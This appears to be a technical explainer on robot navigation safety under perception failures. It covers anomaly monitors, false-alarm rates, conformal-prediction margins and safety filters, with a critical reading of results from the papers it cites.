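The new method is more than ten times as precise as the ensemble, but a 3.30% false-positive rate is still high when each point is classified separately. In a scan with 100,000 ordinary points and 200 on a chair, a threshold that catches 190 of the chair's points would also flag 3,300 ordinary ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the chair. When the software grouped flagged points into objects, it found only about a quarter of the anomalous objects.

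These figures come from roads, where an ordinary office object such as a chair is an anomaly, so they do not predict performance indoors. The detector also relies on class scores, which a range-prediction network does not produce, and a small robot's LiDAR returns far fewer points.

### How many false alarms are too many?

A false-positive rate that sounds low can make a robot useless. If a monitor checks 20 readings per second and wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises

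20 × 60 × 0.01 = 12 false alarms per minute

if errors in different readings are independent. A robot that stops for two seconds each time would spend 24 seconds of every minute standing still. To get down to ten false alarms per hour, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.014%.

A common remedy is to wait for several flagged readings in a row. The table shows how this affects false alarms and how far a robot travels during the added delay at 1.9 m/s, the FutureRay planner's top speed. One column assumes independent errors, and the other assumes that the same 1% comes in runs of ten, as it might if an odd-looking chair stays in view for half a second.

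| Flagged readings needed | False alarms per minute, independent | False alarms per minute, runs of ten | Added delay | Added distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.2 | 0 s | 0 m |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.05 s | 0.10 m |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 1.2 | 0.10 s | 0.19 m |
| 11 | almost 0 | 0 | 0.50 s | 0.95 m |

If errors are independent, waiting for three readings in a row reduces false alarms to about one every 14 hours. If errors come in runs, which is more realistic, such short waits don't help. Waiting for 11 readings works, but at 1.9 m/s the delay increases the distance the robot needs to stop from 1.6 m to about 2.5 m. At that distance, a 3 cm table leg is less than one pixel wide in FutureRay's depth image.

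Waiting for several flags in a row also means missing some real failures. If the monitor has an independent 90% chance of flagging a true failure in each reading, it has a 73% chance of flagging all of the first three readings but only a 31% chance of flagging all of the first 11.

Kang and Seo use a more flexible rule called CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time:

C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

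Here z is the current score, measured in robust standard deviations above its normal level, and k is 3. The alarm sounds when C reaches a threshold h. If h is 10, a single reading with z = 8 raises C by 5, after which ordinary readings bring it back to zero. A steady z = 5 raises C by 2 each time and triggers the alarm on the fifth reading.

With the same scores and target of ten false alarms per hour, CUSUM caught 85 of the 142 events. Reacting to single readings caught 53, and a moving average caught 37. CUSUM raised its alarms a median of 3.72 s after the situation began to look unsafe. This delay is often acceptable on a slope that gets steadily worse, and 64 of the 85 alarms came more than two seconds before the person took over. In a cluttered room, a robot moving at 1 m/s would cover 3.7 m during that 3.72 s delay and probably hit something.

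An alarm's usefulness also depends on how common failures are. The off-road tests had about 42 events per hour of normal driving. If an indoor robot has one dangerous perception failure in an eight-hour day and gets ten false alarms per hour, it will get 80 false alarms that day and at most one correct one. A safety filter, which corrects dangerous commands without waiting for an alarm, avoids some of the delays that false alarms cause.

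### What should the robot do after an alarm?

Stopping is the simplest response and works well for a slow, wheeled robot. The robot can also back up along the path it just took, as InFeR does, since that space is probably still free unless someone has stepped into it. Asking for help is reasonable if alarms are rare and a person is available. These responses need little or no new information from the sensor that may have failed.

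More elaborate systems choose a safe place for the robot to go. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes AESOP, which uses a language model to select a fallback after detecting an unfamiliar situation. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which also plans the route.

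FORTRESS finds fallback locations while the robot is operating normally, because the search can take several seconds per query. A model that processes images and text looks for places that match a description, such as an empty flat roof where a drone could land, and the software stores their locations. Another model lists dangers to avoid, such as being near a person. When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, a conventional planner quickly finds a path to a stored location while avoiding obstacles and the listed dangers. On arrival, the robot does something it can safely sustain, such as landing or hovering.

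On data from an ANYmal robot in a room under construction, FORTRESS classified described situations as safe or dangerous with 90% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and dangerous cases). It could, for example, distinguish a ladder from a person standing on one. Accuracy dropped to 73% and 66% when two other models were used to compare the descriptions. Asking large reasoning models directly gave 64% to 87% and took longer.

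FORTRESS assumes that a monitor has already raised an alarm, so it does not solve the detection problem. It also relies on depth sensors to locate physical obstacles, so if the depth camera has missed a glass partition, the fallback path may lead through it.

A wheeled robot usually stays upright when its motors stop, but a walking robot has to keep placing its feet to stay balanced. If an alarm cuts the power or freezes the joints in mid-stride, the walking robot may fall, so it needs a controlled stop over several steps. Braking at 2 m/s² from 3.1 m/s, the ABS robot's top speed, takes 1.6 s and 2.4 m.

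The walking policy must also keep working during those steps. If it uses camera or LiDAR data to place the feet, the fault that triggered the alarm may also disrupt the stop. A robot halfway up a staircase or over a box may be safer completing the step than standing still. Stopping also does not protect the robot from moving obstacles, such as the hanging box that made REASAN's robot fall.

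## Can perception errors in a new room be bounded in advance?

A runtime monitor raises an alarm only after a reading looks wrong. Engineers can also prepare for errors in advance by measuring how far off a perception network is in a sample of rooms, then keeping the robot at least that much farther from everything it detects. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing this margin that works with any network and assumes no particular distribution of errors. InFeR used conformal prediction to set its alarm threshold.

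### From 99 rooms to a margin

Suppose engineers test a network in n calibration rooms where they know the position of every obstacle, and reduce its performance in each room to one number, the error in that room. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and pick the one with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up and ε is the acceptable probability of failure. If a new room comes from the same source as the calibration rooms, its error is no larger than the k-th smallest with probability at least 1 − ε.

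With n = 99 and ε = 0.15, k = 100 × 0.85 = 85. If the 85th smallest error is 0.6 m, the error in a new room will be at most 0.6 m with probability at least 85%.

This follows from ranking the new room's error together with those of the 99 other rooms. If nothing distinguishes the new room from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has an 85% chance of being among the 85 smallest, in which case it cannot exceed the 85th smallest calibration error. The condition that nothing distinguishes the rooms is called exchangeability, which *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) defines as every ordering of the cases being equally likely.

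A very small ε requires many rooms. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which applies the method to a robot that balances on a ball, gives the condition ε ≥ 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of rooms. With 99 rooms, the lowest possible ε is 1%, and the margin is then the largest error across those rooms. An ε of 0.1% requires at least 999 rooms.

The 85% is also an average over all the sets of 99 rooms the engineers might have picked. For a single set, the true probability is usually between 77% and 91%.

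### One error per room, from the worst viewpoint

*Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to a Unitree Go1 with a depth camera. Its method, PwC, takes the boxes that an existing network, 3DETR, draws around objects and enlarges each one by a calibrated margin. Engineers could similarly calibrate a network that predicts ray distances instead of boxes, using the largest overestimate on any ray as the error.

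A thousand images of the same room provide far less calibration information than a thousand independent cases, because the images resemble each other. Limiting the error in each image also does not limit the error over a run, because one bad image can be enough to cause a collision. *Safe-Ballbot* covers a sequence of N steps by calibrating each step at ε/N. For 100 images and an overall ε of 0.15, each image is calibrated at 0.15%, which requires at least 666 independent calibration cases and usually a much larger margin.

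Closed-loop shift causes another problem, because adding a margin changes the robot's paths from the ones on which the engineers measured the errors.

Mei and colleagues avoid both problems by giving each room a single score, based on its worst viewpoint:

score = smallest q such that, from every viewpoint, the boxes enlarged by q on each side contain all visible parts of the obstacles

For example, if a room needs an enlargement of 0.1 m from one viewpoint, 0.2 m from another and 0.9 m from a third, its score is the largest value, 0.9 m, rather than the average, 0.4 m. A margin of 0.9 m is therefore large enough whichever way the robot goes. Testing every possible viewpoint is impractical, so the calibration and the planner use the same fixed set of sampled positions and speeds.

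PwC also guards against an unlucky choice of calibration rooms by using a stricter rank, chosen so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of rooms the engineers could have drawn. With 400 rooms and ε = 0.15, it uses about the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

### From enlarged boxes to a safe path

As the robot moves, PwC combines its views. A spot that is visible and outside all the enlarged boxes in any one view counts as free from then on. This gradually adds free space that the first, very cautious map left out. But a single bad view could also permanently mark part of an obstacle as free, which is another reason the margin has to be large enough from every viewpoint.

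The planner uses only space that PwC has marked as free, treats hidden areas as off-limits, and rejects any movement that would make a later collision unavoidable. If the enlarged boxes are correct throughout the room, the robot therefore cannot hit anything, and the probability of a collision in a new room is at most ε. This assumes that the obstacles stay still, the robot's position is known, and the planner's model of the robot's movements is accurate.

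Calibration with the real sensor covers both sensor-level and network-level failures, because the score depends only on whether the final boxes contain the obstacles. Mei and colleagues use a conventional planner that avoids mapped obstacles, so the guarantee would not extend to policy-level failures, such as when a learned policy sometimes steers the robot into obstacles it has detected.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

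The simulated rooms measured 8 m by 8 m and contained one to five chairs. With ε = 0.15, calibration in 400 rooms gave a margin of 0.75 m. A comparison method that used conformal prediction on errors averaged over viewpoints gave a margin of only 0.05 m.

Mei and colleagues tested both methods in 100 new rooms. They then repeated the test with a planner that weighted the remaining distance to the goal ten times as heavily, which changed the robot's paths. A misdetection here means the map showed part of an obstacle as free space at some point in the run.

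| Method | Weight on remaining distance | Runs with a collision | Runs with a misdetection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| PwC | 10 | 0% | 2% |
| Averaged errors | 1 | 14% | 54% |
| Averaged errors | 10 | 2% | 64% |

The paper's tables do not fully agree. For what seem to be the same settings, other tables give a 7% misdetection rate for PwC and a 1% collision rate for the averaged method. PwC's misdetection rate is below its 15% limit either way, and the averaged method's is far above it.

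Calibration also did better than a rule of thumb that enlarged boxes more when the network was less confident. The rule of thumb led to misdetections in 67% of runs and collisions in 3%, though the robot reached its goal slightly more often (97%, compared with 90% for PwC).

On the real robot, Mei and colleagues used a margin of 0.73 m and compared PwC with the averaged method in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. At an average speed of 0.4 m/s, PwC avoided collisions in 90% of runs, while the averaged method had collisions in half of its runs and misdetections in all of them. The reported reduction in misdetections implies that PwC had them in about two runs, so at least one of its three collisions probably had another cause, such as an error in the robot's estimate of its own position.

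They then raised the speed to 1.5 m/s and tested 15 new arrangements. PwC collided in 20% of runs and reached the goal in 53%, while the averaged method collided in 67% and reached the goal in 33%. PwC's collision rate is above the promised 15%, but it represents only three collisions. If the true rate were exactly 15%, there would be a 40% chance of three or more. The slower runs are also inconclusive, since three collisions in 30 are compatible with a true rate of up to 27%. The experiments provide good evidence that PwC is safer than the averaged method, but very little evidence about whether the limit holds on a real robot.

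The guarantee did not strictly apply to those runs because the calibration rooms were simulated. Mei and colleagues used depth images as input to keep the gap between simulation and reality small, but no calculation shows that it was small enough.

### What a 15% limit allows

If a robot has an independent 15% chance of failure in each new room, it has an 80% chance of at least one failure across ten rooms. Lowering the limit to 1% per room with the same 99% confidence would take at least 459 calibration rooms. With exactly 459, the worst room would determine the margin for all the others.

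The limit also applies only to the average failure rate across rooms. Suppose that 10% of the rooms in an office building have glass walls and the robot fails in all of them, while it fails in 5% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 14.5%, so any limit above that still holds. In a new building where every room has glass walls, the robot would fail in every room. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which predicts where objects will move, warns that its guarantee may not hold in a particular scene.

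Robot developers would prefer a guarantee for the room the robot is in now. Marques and Berenson point out that a finite amount of calibration data can't provide one unless the method allows for every possible outcome, which here would mean treating the whole floor as occupied.

A margin also works much better for obstacles that the network slightly misplaces than for those it misses. If a range-prediction network reports a table leg at 4 m when it is at 1 m, the error is 3 m. If this happens in 15 or more of the 99 calibration rooms, the margin is at least 3 m and the robot can hardly move. If it happens in 14 or fewer, those rooms fall within the allowed 15% and the leg may not affect the margin, which can therefore leave out the most dangerous errors.

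### What the repairs for new kinds of rooms assume

If the new rooms differ from the calibration rooms, the original guarantee no longer applies. Several methods are designed to restore it, but each requires some information about how the rooms differ.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new building. If 10% of the calibration rooms have dark floors but 50% of the new building's rooms do, each dark-floored room counts five times as much as before, and each of the others a little over half as much. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) suggests this approach for changes in weather, lighting or sensors. Engineers must know or estimate how common each kind of room is, and the errors in dark-floored rooms must be the same in both places. The method can't account for glass doors if no calibration room had one.

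Robust conformal prediction assumes a limit on the size of the shift. For example, suppose the probability that a room's error falls in any given range changes by at most 10 percentage points. To keep the failure rate below 15%, engineers can calibrate for 5% by setting the margin at the 95th smallest of 99 errors instead of the 85th. If the probability could change by 15 points or more, no finite margin is enough. The limit is hard to know before anyone has tested the robot in the new building.

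Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (*When Environments Shift*, 2026) assume instead that the robot can observe a quantity that describes the shift, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model then produces artificial calibration data for the observed value, and a robust margin allows for the model's errors. They tested this method with simulated moving agents. A robot could probably measure smoke or darkness well enough to use it, but measuring how much glass it has failed to detect in a room is close to the original problem.

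Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margin during operation, widening it after errors and narrowing it when there are none. Rahaman and colleagues note that its guarantee holds only on average over time, so it doesn't ensure safety at each moment. The method also requires feedback on when the perception network was wrong, and a robot may get that feedback only by hitting an object the network missed, such as a table leg.

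Changing the sensor also shifts the data. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) transfers an existing calibration to a new sensor using paired recordings from both sensors, without new ground-truth measurements. A team replacing a depth camera would therefore have to run the old and new cameras side by side.

People react to the robot, so they cause a distribution shift that furniture does not. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that a new robot plan changes how people move, which invalidates a margin calibrated on their earlier movements. PwC's method of testing every viewpoint does not solve this because it assumes that obstacles stay still.

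### A doorway that closes

A robot 0.5 m wide has 0.2 m to spare on each side of a 0.9 m doorway. If the software adds a margin of more than 0.2 m to each side of the door frame, the map shows no way through. In general, the narrowest gap the robot can use is its width plus twice the margin.

| Margin on each side | Where it comes from | Narrowest gap for the 0.5 m robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | Averaged errors | 0.6 m |
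| 0.20 m | Largest margin that leaves the doorway open | 0.9 m |
| 0.65 m | PwC with a network retrained on similar rooms | 1.8 m |
| 0.75 m | PwC | 2.0 m |
| 1.10 m | PwC with randomly rotated chairs | 2.7 m |

The narrow paths in Mei and colleagues' real tests were about 1.8 m wide, twice the width of the doorway.

Combining several views may still leave the doorway blocked. If the network outlines the frame perfectly from every viewpoint, all the enlarged boxes are identical, so combining them removes none of the margin. The robot loses this space because the network made large errors in other rooms.

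*KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026) criticises the common practice of lowering the confidence level when the margin blocks a route. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025), for example, falls back to the highest confidence level that still leaves a path. If half of the calibration rooms had errors above 0.2 m, getting through the doorway would mean accepting a failure probability of about 50% instead of 15%.

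### Smaller margins without a weaker guarantee

A more accurate network needs a smaller margin. When Mei and colleagues retrained 3DETR on 200 rooms and calibrated it on another 200, the margin fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94% of runs. Using 300 rooms for retraining and only 100 for calibration raised the margin to 0.93 m and lowered the success rate to 76%. With only 100 calibration errors, the margin must be set at about the 94th smallest to keep the same confidence.

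PwC marks obstacles on the map with boxes that line up with the walls, so they fit a rotated chair badly. The extended version of the paper replaces the boxes with a network that estimates the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface, and calibrates the distance at which a point counts as occupied. In rooms with rotated chairs, this increased the share of runs that reached the goal by 46% according to the abstract, or 40% according to the main text, still without collisions.

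Another option is to use different margins in different conditions. Kim and Kim sort LiDAR readings into four classes by comparing the number of beams that return with the number expected from the map. Each class gets its own margin, so thick smoke in one direction does not make the robot treat a clear passage in another as blocked. They tested this on recordings from a tracked robot in indoor smoke, aiming to cover 90% of the unsafe map cells. A single margin covered 87.3% in the thickest smoke and 91.3% in the clearest air. Separate margins brought every class close to the target, though the single margin's shortfall in the thickest smoke was small enough to be chance.

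A fixed buffer of 0.3 m contained 57% of the unsafe cells, compared with 92% for the calibrated margins. But the calibrated margins marked 77% of the cells as off-limits, compared with 26% for the fixed buffer.

Kim and Kim acknowledge that their guarantee applies to each map cell, while PwC's applies to a whole run. Theirs is weaker because a robot passes many cells, and a 10% chance of error at each one can add up to a high chance of collision.

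They also compared planners on 189 matched pairs of simulated drone flights through a tunnel. The usual approach adds a second safety buffer around the calibrated margin. Their planner omits this buffer and instead checks that the drone can always brake in time. With their planner, the drone entered the off-limits area in 8 flights, compared with 27 for the usual approach, and reached the goal in 132, compared with 126. The difference in goals reached could easily be chance. In clear air with the wider of two margins, the drone reached the goal in only 28 of 48 flights with their planner, compared with 41 with the usual approach, partly because their planner sometimes found no acceptable path from the start.

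### When the caution is worth it

The value of a large margin depends on the width of the gaps and the harm a collision would do. In a warehouse with aisles 3 m wide, a margin of 0.75 m on each side leaves 1.5 m for the 0.5 m robot, so the margin barely restricts its movement. A margin that large makes sense there for a heavy or fast machine, provided the engineers have calibrated it in similar warehouses.

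In a furnished flat, the same margin would confine the robot to one room. The owner of a light, slow robot would probably accept more bumps so that it could get through doors. The choice is harder for a heavy robot in a home with small children, where collisions and impassable doorways both matter. The engineers could have it stop at each narrow gap and ask a person for help, or let it through slowly with a smaller margin, but with the smaller margin the original guarantee would no longer hold in those gaps.

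## Can a separate safety filter prevent the collision?

A safety filter changes motion commands that would lead to a collision, and engineers can add one without retraining the policy. The filter's value depends largely on where it gets its information about obstacles. If the filter and the policy share a faulty sensor or network, they miss the same obstacles, and the filter lets dangerous commands through.

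Suppose a robot's perception misses 1% of the obstacles in its path, and its policy steers into 5% of the obstacles that perception detects correctly. The table shows how many obstacles the robot would hit with different filters. The last row assumes that the filter's own perception also misses 1% of obstacles, independently of the policy's.

| Filter | Corrects 90% of the dangers it detects | Corrects all the dangers it detects |
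|---|---|---|
| None | 5.95% | 5.95% |
| Uses the policy's perception | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Has its own perception | 0.65% | 0.06% |

A filter that shares the policy's perception can remove nearly all the policy's own mistakes, but it cannot reduce the failure rate below the 1% that perception misses. The estimate in the last row is optimistic because two sensors often miss the same glass door.

### How the ABS shield predicts a collision

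The ABS shield switches from the main policy, called the agile policy, to a recovery policy when a collision seems likely. The switch is based on a reach-avoid network's estimate of whether the agile policy would reach the goal from the current state without hitting anything.

He and colleagues define the value that this network learns with a recursion, which calculates the value of each moment from the value of the next:

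V(now) = max{ ζ(now), min{ l(now), V(next) } }

Here ζ is 1 during a collision and −1 otherwise, while l is negative within 0.5 m of the goal and positive elsewhere. A negative V means the agile policy will succeed. A moment is safe if the robot is not colliding and either has reached the goal or will be safe at the next moment.

For example, a robot starts 5 m from its goal, where l is 0.98, and stops 0.25 m from it, where l is −0.6. If it touches nothing, V is −0.6 at the end, and the recursion gives the same value at the start. If the robot hits a table leg on the way, V is 1 at the collision and positive at every earlier moment. V is also positive if the robot never arrives.

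The network learned these values from 200,000 simulated runs of the agile policy. Its inputs are the robot's velocity and turning rate, the position of the goal and the 11 ray distances. He and colleagues found that an abrupt jump in ζ at collision made the values hard to learn, so they raised ζ gradually from −0.8 to 1 over the last ten steps. Without this change, the full system collided in 14.7% of simulated runs instead of 5.7%.

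When the estimate reaches −0.05, the software searches for the velocity command that brings the robot closest to the goal over the next 0.05 s while keeping the estimate below −0.05. The recovery policy follows these commands until the agile policy is safe again. The exact threshold matters little, as collision rates stayed between 4.3% and 5.8% for thresholds from −0.1 to −0.001.

### Why the shield cannot replace a missing ray

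The shield cut the collision rate in simulation from 21.7% to 5.7%, while the average speed of successful runs fell from 2.39 to 2.08 m/s. The tests very likely used exact distances, so they provide no evidence that the shield corrects perception errors.

On the real robot, the reach-avoid network receives the same predicted rays as the agile policy. If the ray-prediction network predicts 4.0 m when a table leg is 1.0 m away, the reach-avoid network evaluates the scene as if the leg were absent. The search for a safe command uses the same 11 distances, and the recovery policy has no obstacle input of its own, so all of these components fail together. The collision in the dim corridor fits this pattern, because it happened with the shield on. REASAN's learned shield has the same weakness because it also relies on predicted distances.

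The reach-avoid network was also trained among the same kind of wide cylinders as the agile policy, so the shield may misjudge a thin table leg even if all 11 distances are correct.

He and colleagues also mention that the reach-avoid network learned only from static obstacles, so an object may hit the robot if it moves faster than the robot can under the recovery policy.

### A filter built directly from laser points

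A filter can avoid some shared faults by using sensor data that no neural network has processed. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (Compton, Olkin and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in RoM-Nav, a navigation system for the Unitree G1 humanoid. Its policy receives LiDAR scans and depth images through learned encoders and outputs a walking velocity. A separate walking policy moves the legs.

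The policy was trained first on a simplified robot that slides across a floor plan, then on the full simulated humanoid. Its training obstacles were geometric shapes, including railings and other thin features. It reached its goal within 45 s in 82.3% of 1,024 new simulated runs, compared with 62.2% for a policy trained only on the humanoid.

The filter checks the policy's velocity against a map made directly from the LiDAR points:

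1. The software removes points on the floor and projects the rest onto a flat grid with cells 5 cm wide.
2. It enlarges the occupied areas by the robot's radius, so that it can treat the robot as a single point.
3. It calculates a smooth function h that is zero at the edges of the enlarged obstacles and positive in free space.
4. It changes the velocity as little as possible to satisfy a condition based on h.

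To calculate h, the filter solves Poisson's equation in the free space:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² = f, with f < 0, and h = 0 at the obstacles

The Poisson solution resembles a rubber sheet fixed along the edges of the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (Bahati, Bena and Ames, 2025) introduced this method as an alternative to using the distance to the nearest obstacle. The Poisson solution is smooth halfway between two obstacles, whereas distance has a sharp ridge there because the direction to the nearest obstacle flips. This ridge can make a controller's commands jump.

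### The smallest change that keeps the robot safe

The robot starts where h is positive and has to keep it from falling below zero. The filter enforces a barrier condition, which limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α h

RoM-Nav uses α = 0.75 per second. The closer the robot gets to an obstacle, the smaller h becomes and the more slowly the robot may approach. Among all velocities v that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's velocity v_des:

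minimise |v − v_des|² subject to ∇h · v ≥ −α h

A corridor shows the effect. Suppose the robot's centre has a strip of width w between the enlarged walls, and f is constant. At a distance x from the nearer edge, h is proportional to x(w − x), which gives this limit on the speed towards that edge:

speed ≤ 0.75 × x(w − x) / (w − 2x)

With w = 1 m, the limit is 0.9 m/s at x = 40 cm, 0.2 m/s at x = 20 cm and 0.04 m/s at x = 5 cm. If the policy requests 0.8 m/s forwards and 0.25 m/s sideways at x = 20 cm, the filter reduces the sideways speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the forward speed unchanged. The robot can therefore keep moving along a wall without touching it.

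The calculation treats the robot as a point that changes velocity instantly, but a walking robot needs time to do so. RoM-Nav takes its filter from *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026), whose safety proof assumes that the robot follows velocity commands accurately. The full system in *Layered Safety* also plans a short path ahead, because a filter that accounts only for the present moment can block a command without finding a way round the obstacle. RoM-Nav relies on its policy to find that way round.

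### When an empty cell counts as free

The proof also depends on the map. Yamaguchi and colleagues' method first marks a cell as occupied if it contains a laser point and as free otherwise. It then blurs this map so that nearby points strengthen one another. Confidence that a cell is occupied rises while the cell's blurred value is above a threshold and decays otherwise. The cell becomes occupied when confidence passes an upper limit, and free again only when it falls below a lower one.

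These steps fill many of the gaps between laser points. In a static scene, the finished map marked every cell that was occupied in an overhead video, while the raw points marked 47% of them. When the researchers rolled a ball through the scene, the map marked 98% of the occupied cells and the raw points marked 11%.

However, the method gives less weight to isolated points by design, and a distant chair leg may produce only one. Confidence also takes time to build. If it grows as 1 − e^(−5t) and the upper limit is 0.8 (both invented values), a new obstacle appears on the map after 0.32 s, during which a robot walking at 1 m/s covers 32 cm. An obstacle that returns no points never appears on the map, so the filter allows the robot to walk into it.

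### Trials with ladders and hanging tubes

Compton and colleagues tested RoM-Nav on the real robot in three settings. The first had solid, convex obstacles like those in training. The second had two ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out of them. The third had thin cardboard tubes hanging at head height, which were very small targets for the LiDAR. In each setting, the robot travelled between the same ten pairs of start and goal positions, once with the filter and once without.

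| Obstacles | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Mean time without filter | Mean time with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar shapes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 s | 6.7 s |
| Ladders with protruding tubes | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.5 s | 11.0 s |
| Hanging tubes | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.5 s | 6.9 s |

The robot reached its goal in all 60 runs, including the six with a collision, so the success rate alone would not have shown the collisions. The filter's main drawback was the time it added, especially around the ladders, where its times varied widely.

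If the filter made no difference, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that all six collisions happened in the unfiltered runs. This is fairly good evidence that the filter helps, but much weaker evidence of how often it fails, because zero collisions in ten filtered runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 26%.

The trials also suggest that the learned encoder or the policy caused the six collisions. The filter used the same LiDAR and kept the robot away from the same tubes, so the scans probably contained enough points on them. A filter that bypasses the encoder and the policy can catch such failures, but the ABS shield cannot if the ray-prediction network is at fault.

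### A glass door covered with cardboard

A sensor-level failure affects both RoM-Nav's policy and its filter. In one longer trial, Compton and colleagues covered a glass door and window with a cardboard sheet because the robot might otherwise have tried to walk through them. They conclude that LiDAR is not sufficient for navigating near transparent obstacles.

When a glass pane returns no laser points, its grid cells are empty and the barrier function h is positive across the doorway. The filter then satisfies its barrier condition even as the robot walks into the glass. The downward-facing depth camera does not help because the filter uses only the LiDAR.

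The flat map can also cause false-unsafe errors. Because it doesn't record height, an object that the robot could step over or duck under blocks the whole cell. Compton and colleagues warn that the filter could close a route that the policy treats as passable, although they did not observe this in their trials.

### One filter for different policies

The ABS shield predicts failures of one policy, so engineers have to retrain it whenever that policy changes. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) instead describes a filter that calculates whether any sequence of commands could keep the robot safe. This filter can therefore work with a learned policy, a conventional planner or a person with a remote control.

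The calculation also allows for disturbances, such as a slippery floor that carries the robot sideways. It defines a safety value:

V(x) = max over commands, min over disturbances, of the smallest clearance on the robot's path

Here x is the robot's position and direction, and clearance is its distance to the nearest obstacle. If V is 0.6 m, the robot can keep at least 0.6 m from every obstacle, even if each disturbance pushes it in the worst direction. If V is zero or negative, a collision may be unavoidable. The filter treats the robot as a simple vehicle with a forward speed of up to 2 m/s and a limited turning rate.

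Calculating V exactly takes too long on a moving robot, so Lin and colleagues calculated it in advance for 1,000 simulated scenes. Each scene contained one to ten round obstacles with radii of 0.1 to 1 m, spread over an area of 10 m by 10 m. They then trained a network to estimate V from 100 LiDAR distances, the robot's state and a limit on the size of the disturbances.

### Measuring the floor's effect while walking

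The filter estimates the disturbances from the robot's own movement. It compares the robot's current position with the one the simple model predicted from its position two seconds ago. If the robot is 40 cm from the predicted point, the average disturbance was 0.2 m/s. The filter discards the most extreme 20% of the estimates from the last two seconds and sets the limit two standard deviations above the average of the rest.

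Lin and colleagues also used conformal prediction to allow for the network's errors. In simulated validation scenes, the network overestimated V by more than 0.22 m in at most 10% of cases, by more than 0.49 m in at most 1%, and by more than 0.99 m in at most 0.1%. They chose 0.49 m as the margin. The filter leaves commands unchanged while the estimate of V is above this margin. Below it, the filter selects the command closest to the original that should keep V from falling, even under the worst disturbance within the limit. If no command can do so, it selects the one that violates this condition least.

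### Tests on a slippery floor

In 100 simulated runs with unusual floor friction and extra or reduced weight, the ABS agile policy collided in 25% without a filter, 20% with its own shield and 9% with Lin and colleagues' filter. Average speed fell from 2.10 m/s without a filter to 1.22 m/s with theirs. The ABS shield helped much less here than in its original tests, probably because it cannot detect that the robot is sliding.

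They then tested a real Unitree Go1 in a maze of walls and round obstacles. For half the runs, they put an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. The table gives the number of collisions in ten runs for each combination of planner and walking controller.

| Planner and walking controller | Normal floor, no filter | Normal floor, with filter | Slippery floor, no filter | Slippery floor, with filter |
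|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS agile policy | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Obstacle-avoiding planner, learned walking | 5 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Goal-seeking planner, learned walking | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Obstacle-avoiding planner, Unitree's walking | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Goal-seeking planner, Unitree's walking | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

The filter reduced collisions from 79 to 10 in 100 runs, and only three filtered runs timed out. With its own shield, the ABS policy collided in one run on the normal floor and eight on the slippery one. The goal-seeking planner has no obstacle avoidance, so the filter alone prevented most of its collisions.

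These results are strong evidence that the filter can correct bad commands and account for slipping. They do not test perception failures, because the walls and round obstacles are easy for a LiDAR to detect.

### A safety filter with unfamiliar readings

This method accounts for disturbances that move the robot, but not for obstacles missing from the scan. If the scanner measures the wall behind a glass door, V describes a room without the door. The 100 directions are also 3.6° apart, so if the software only samples the scan in these directions, it misses a 3 cm thick table leg 1 m away in about half of the leg's possible positions.

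The filter can also fail on unfamiliar scans, because a neural network estimates V. It failed this way in narrow indoor corridors. Lin and colleagues had trained the network among scattered round obstacles, with no walls, and they believe the corridor scans were too different from the training scans. To make the robot perform well, they discarded all LiDAR readings outside a 90° sector in front of it.

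They also removed the 0.49 m margin because it made the robot too cautious in tight spaces. The filter would always be active in a passage where the best available clearance was less than 0.49 m. But in their earlier simulations, removing the margin raised the collision rate from 9% to 19% with the ABS policy, and from 8% to 55% with a planner that ignored obstacles. The corridor demonstrations therefore used a weaker filter than the main tests, and they have no published success rates. The filter may need the same changes in a cluttered room, even though errors there leave the least room for correction.

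### What industrial standards require

A physically separate sensor can protect a robot even if its main LiDAR or camera fails. Industrial vehicles already use such protection. ISO 3691-4, the fourth part of *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023), sets out the rules for driverless trucks. It also covers machines sold as autonomous mobile robots if they carry loads in industrial settings.

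The standard describes two kinds of protective device. A bumper senses pressure and signals the truck to stop when it touches something. A virtual bumper detects objects without contact and can signal the truck to stop, slow down or change its path. ISO gives the example of optical devices that respond to diffuse reflection, the type used in safety laser scanners.

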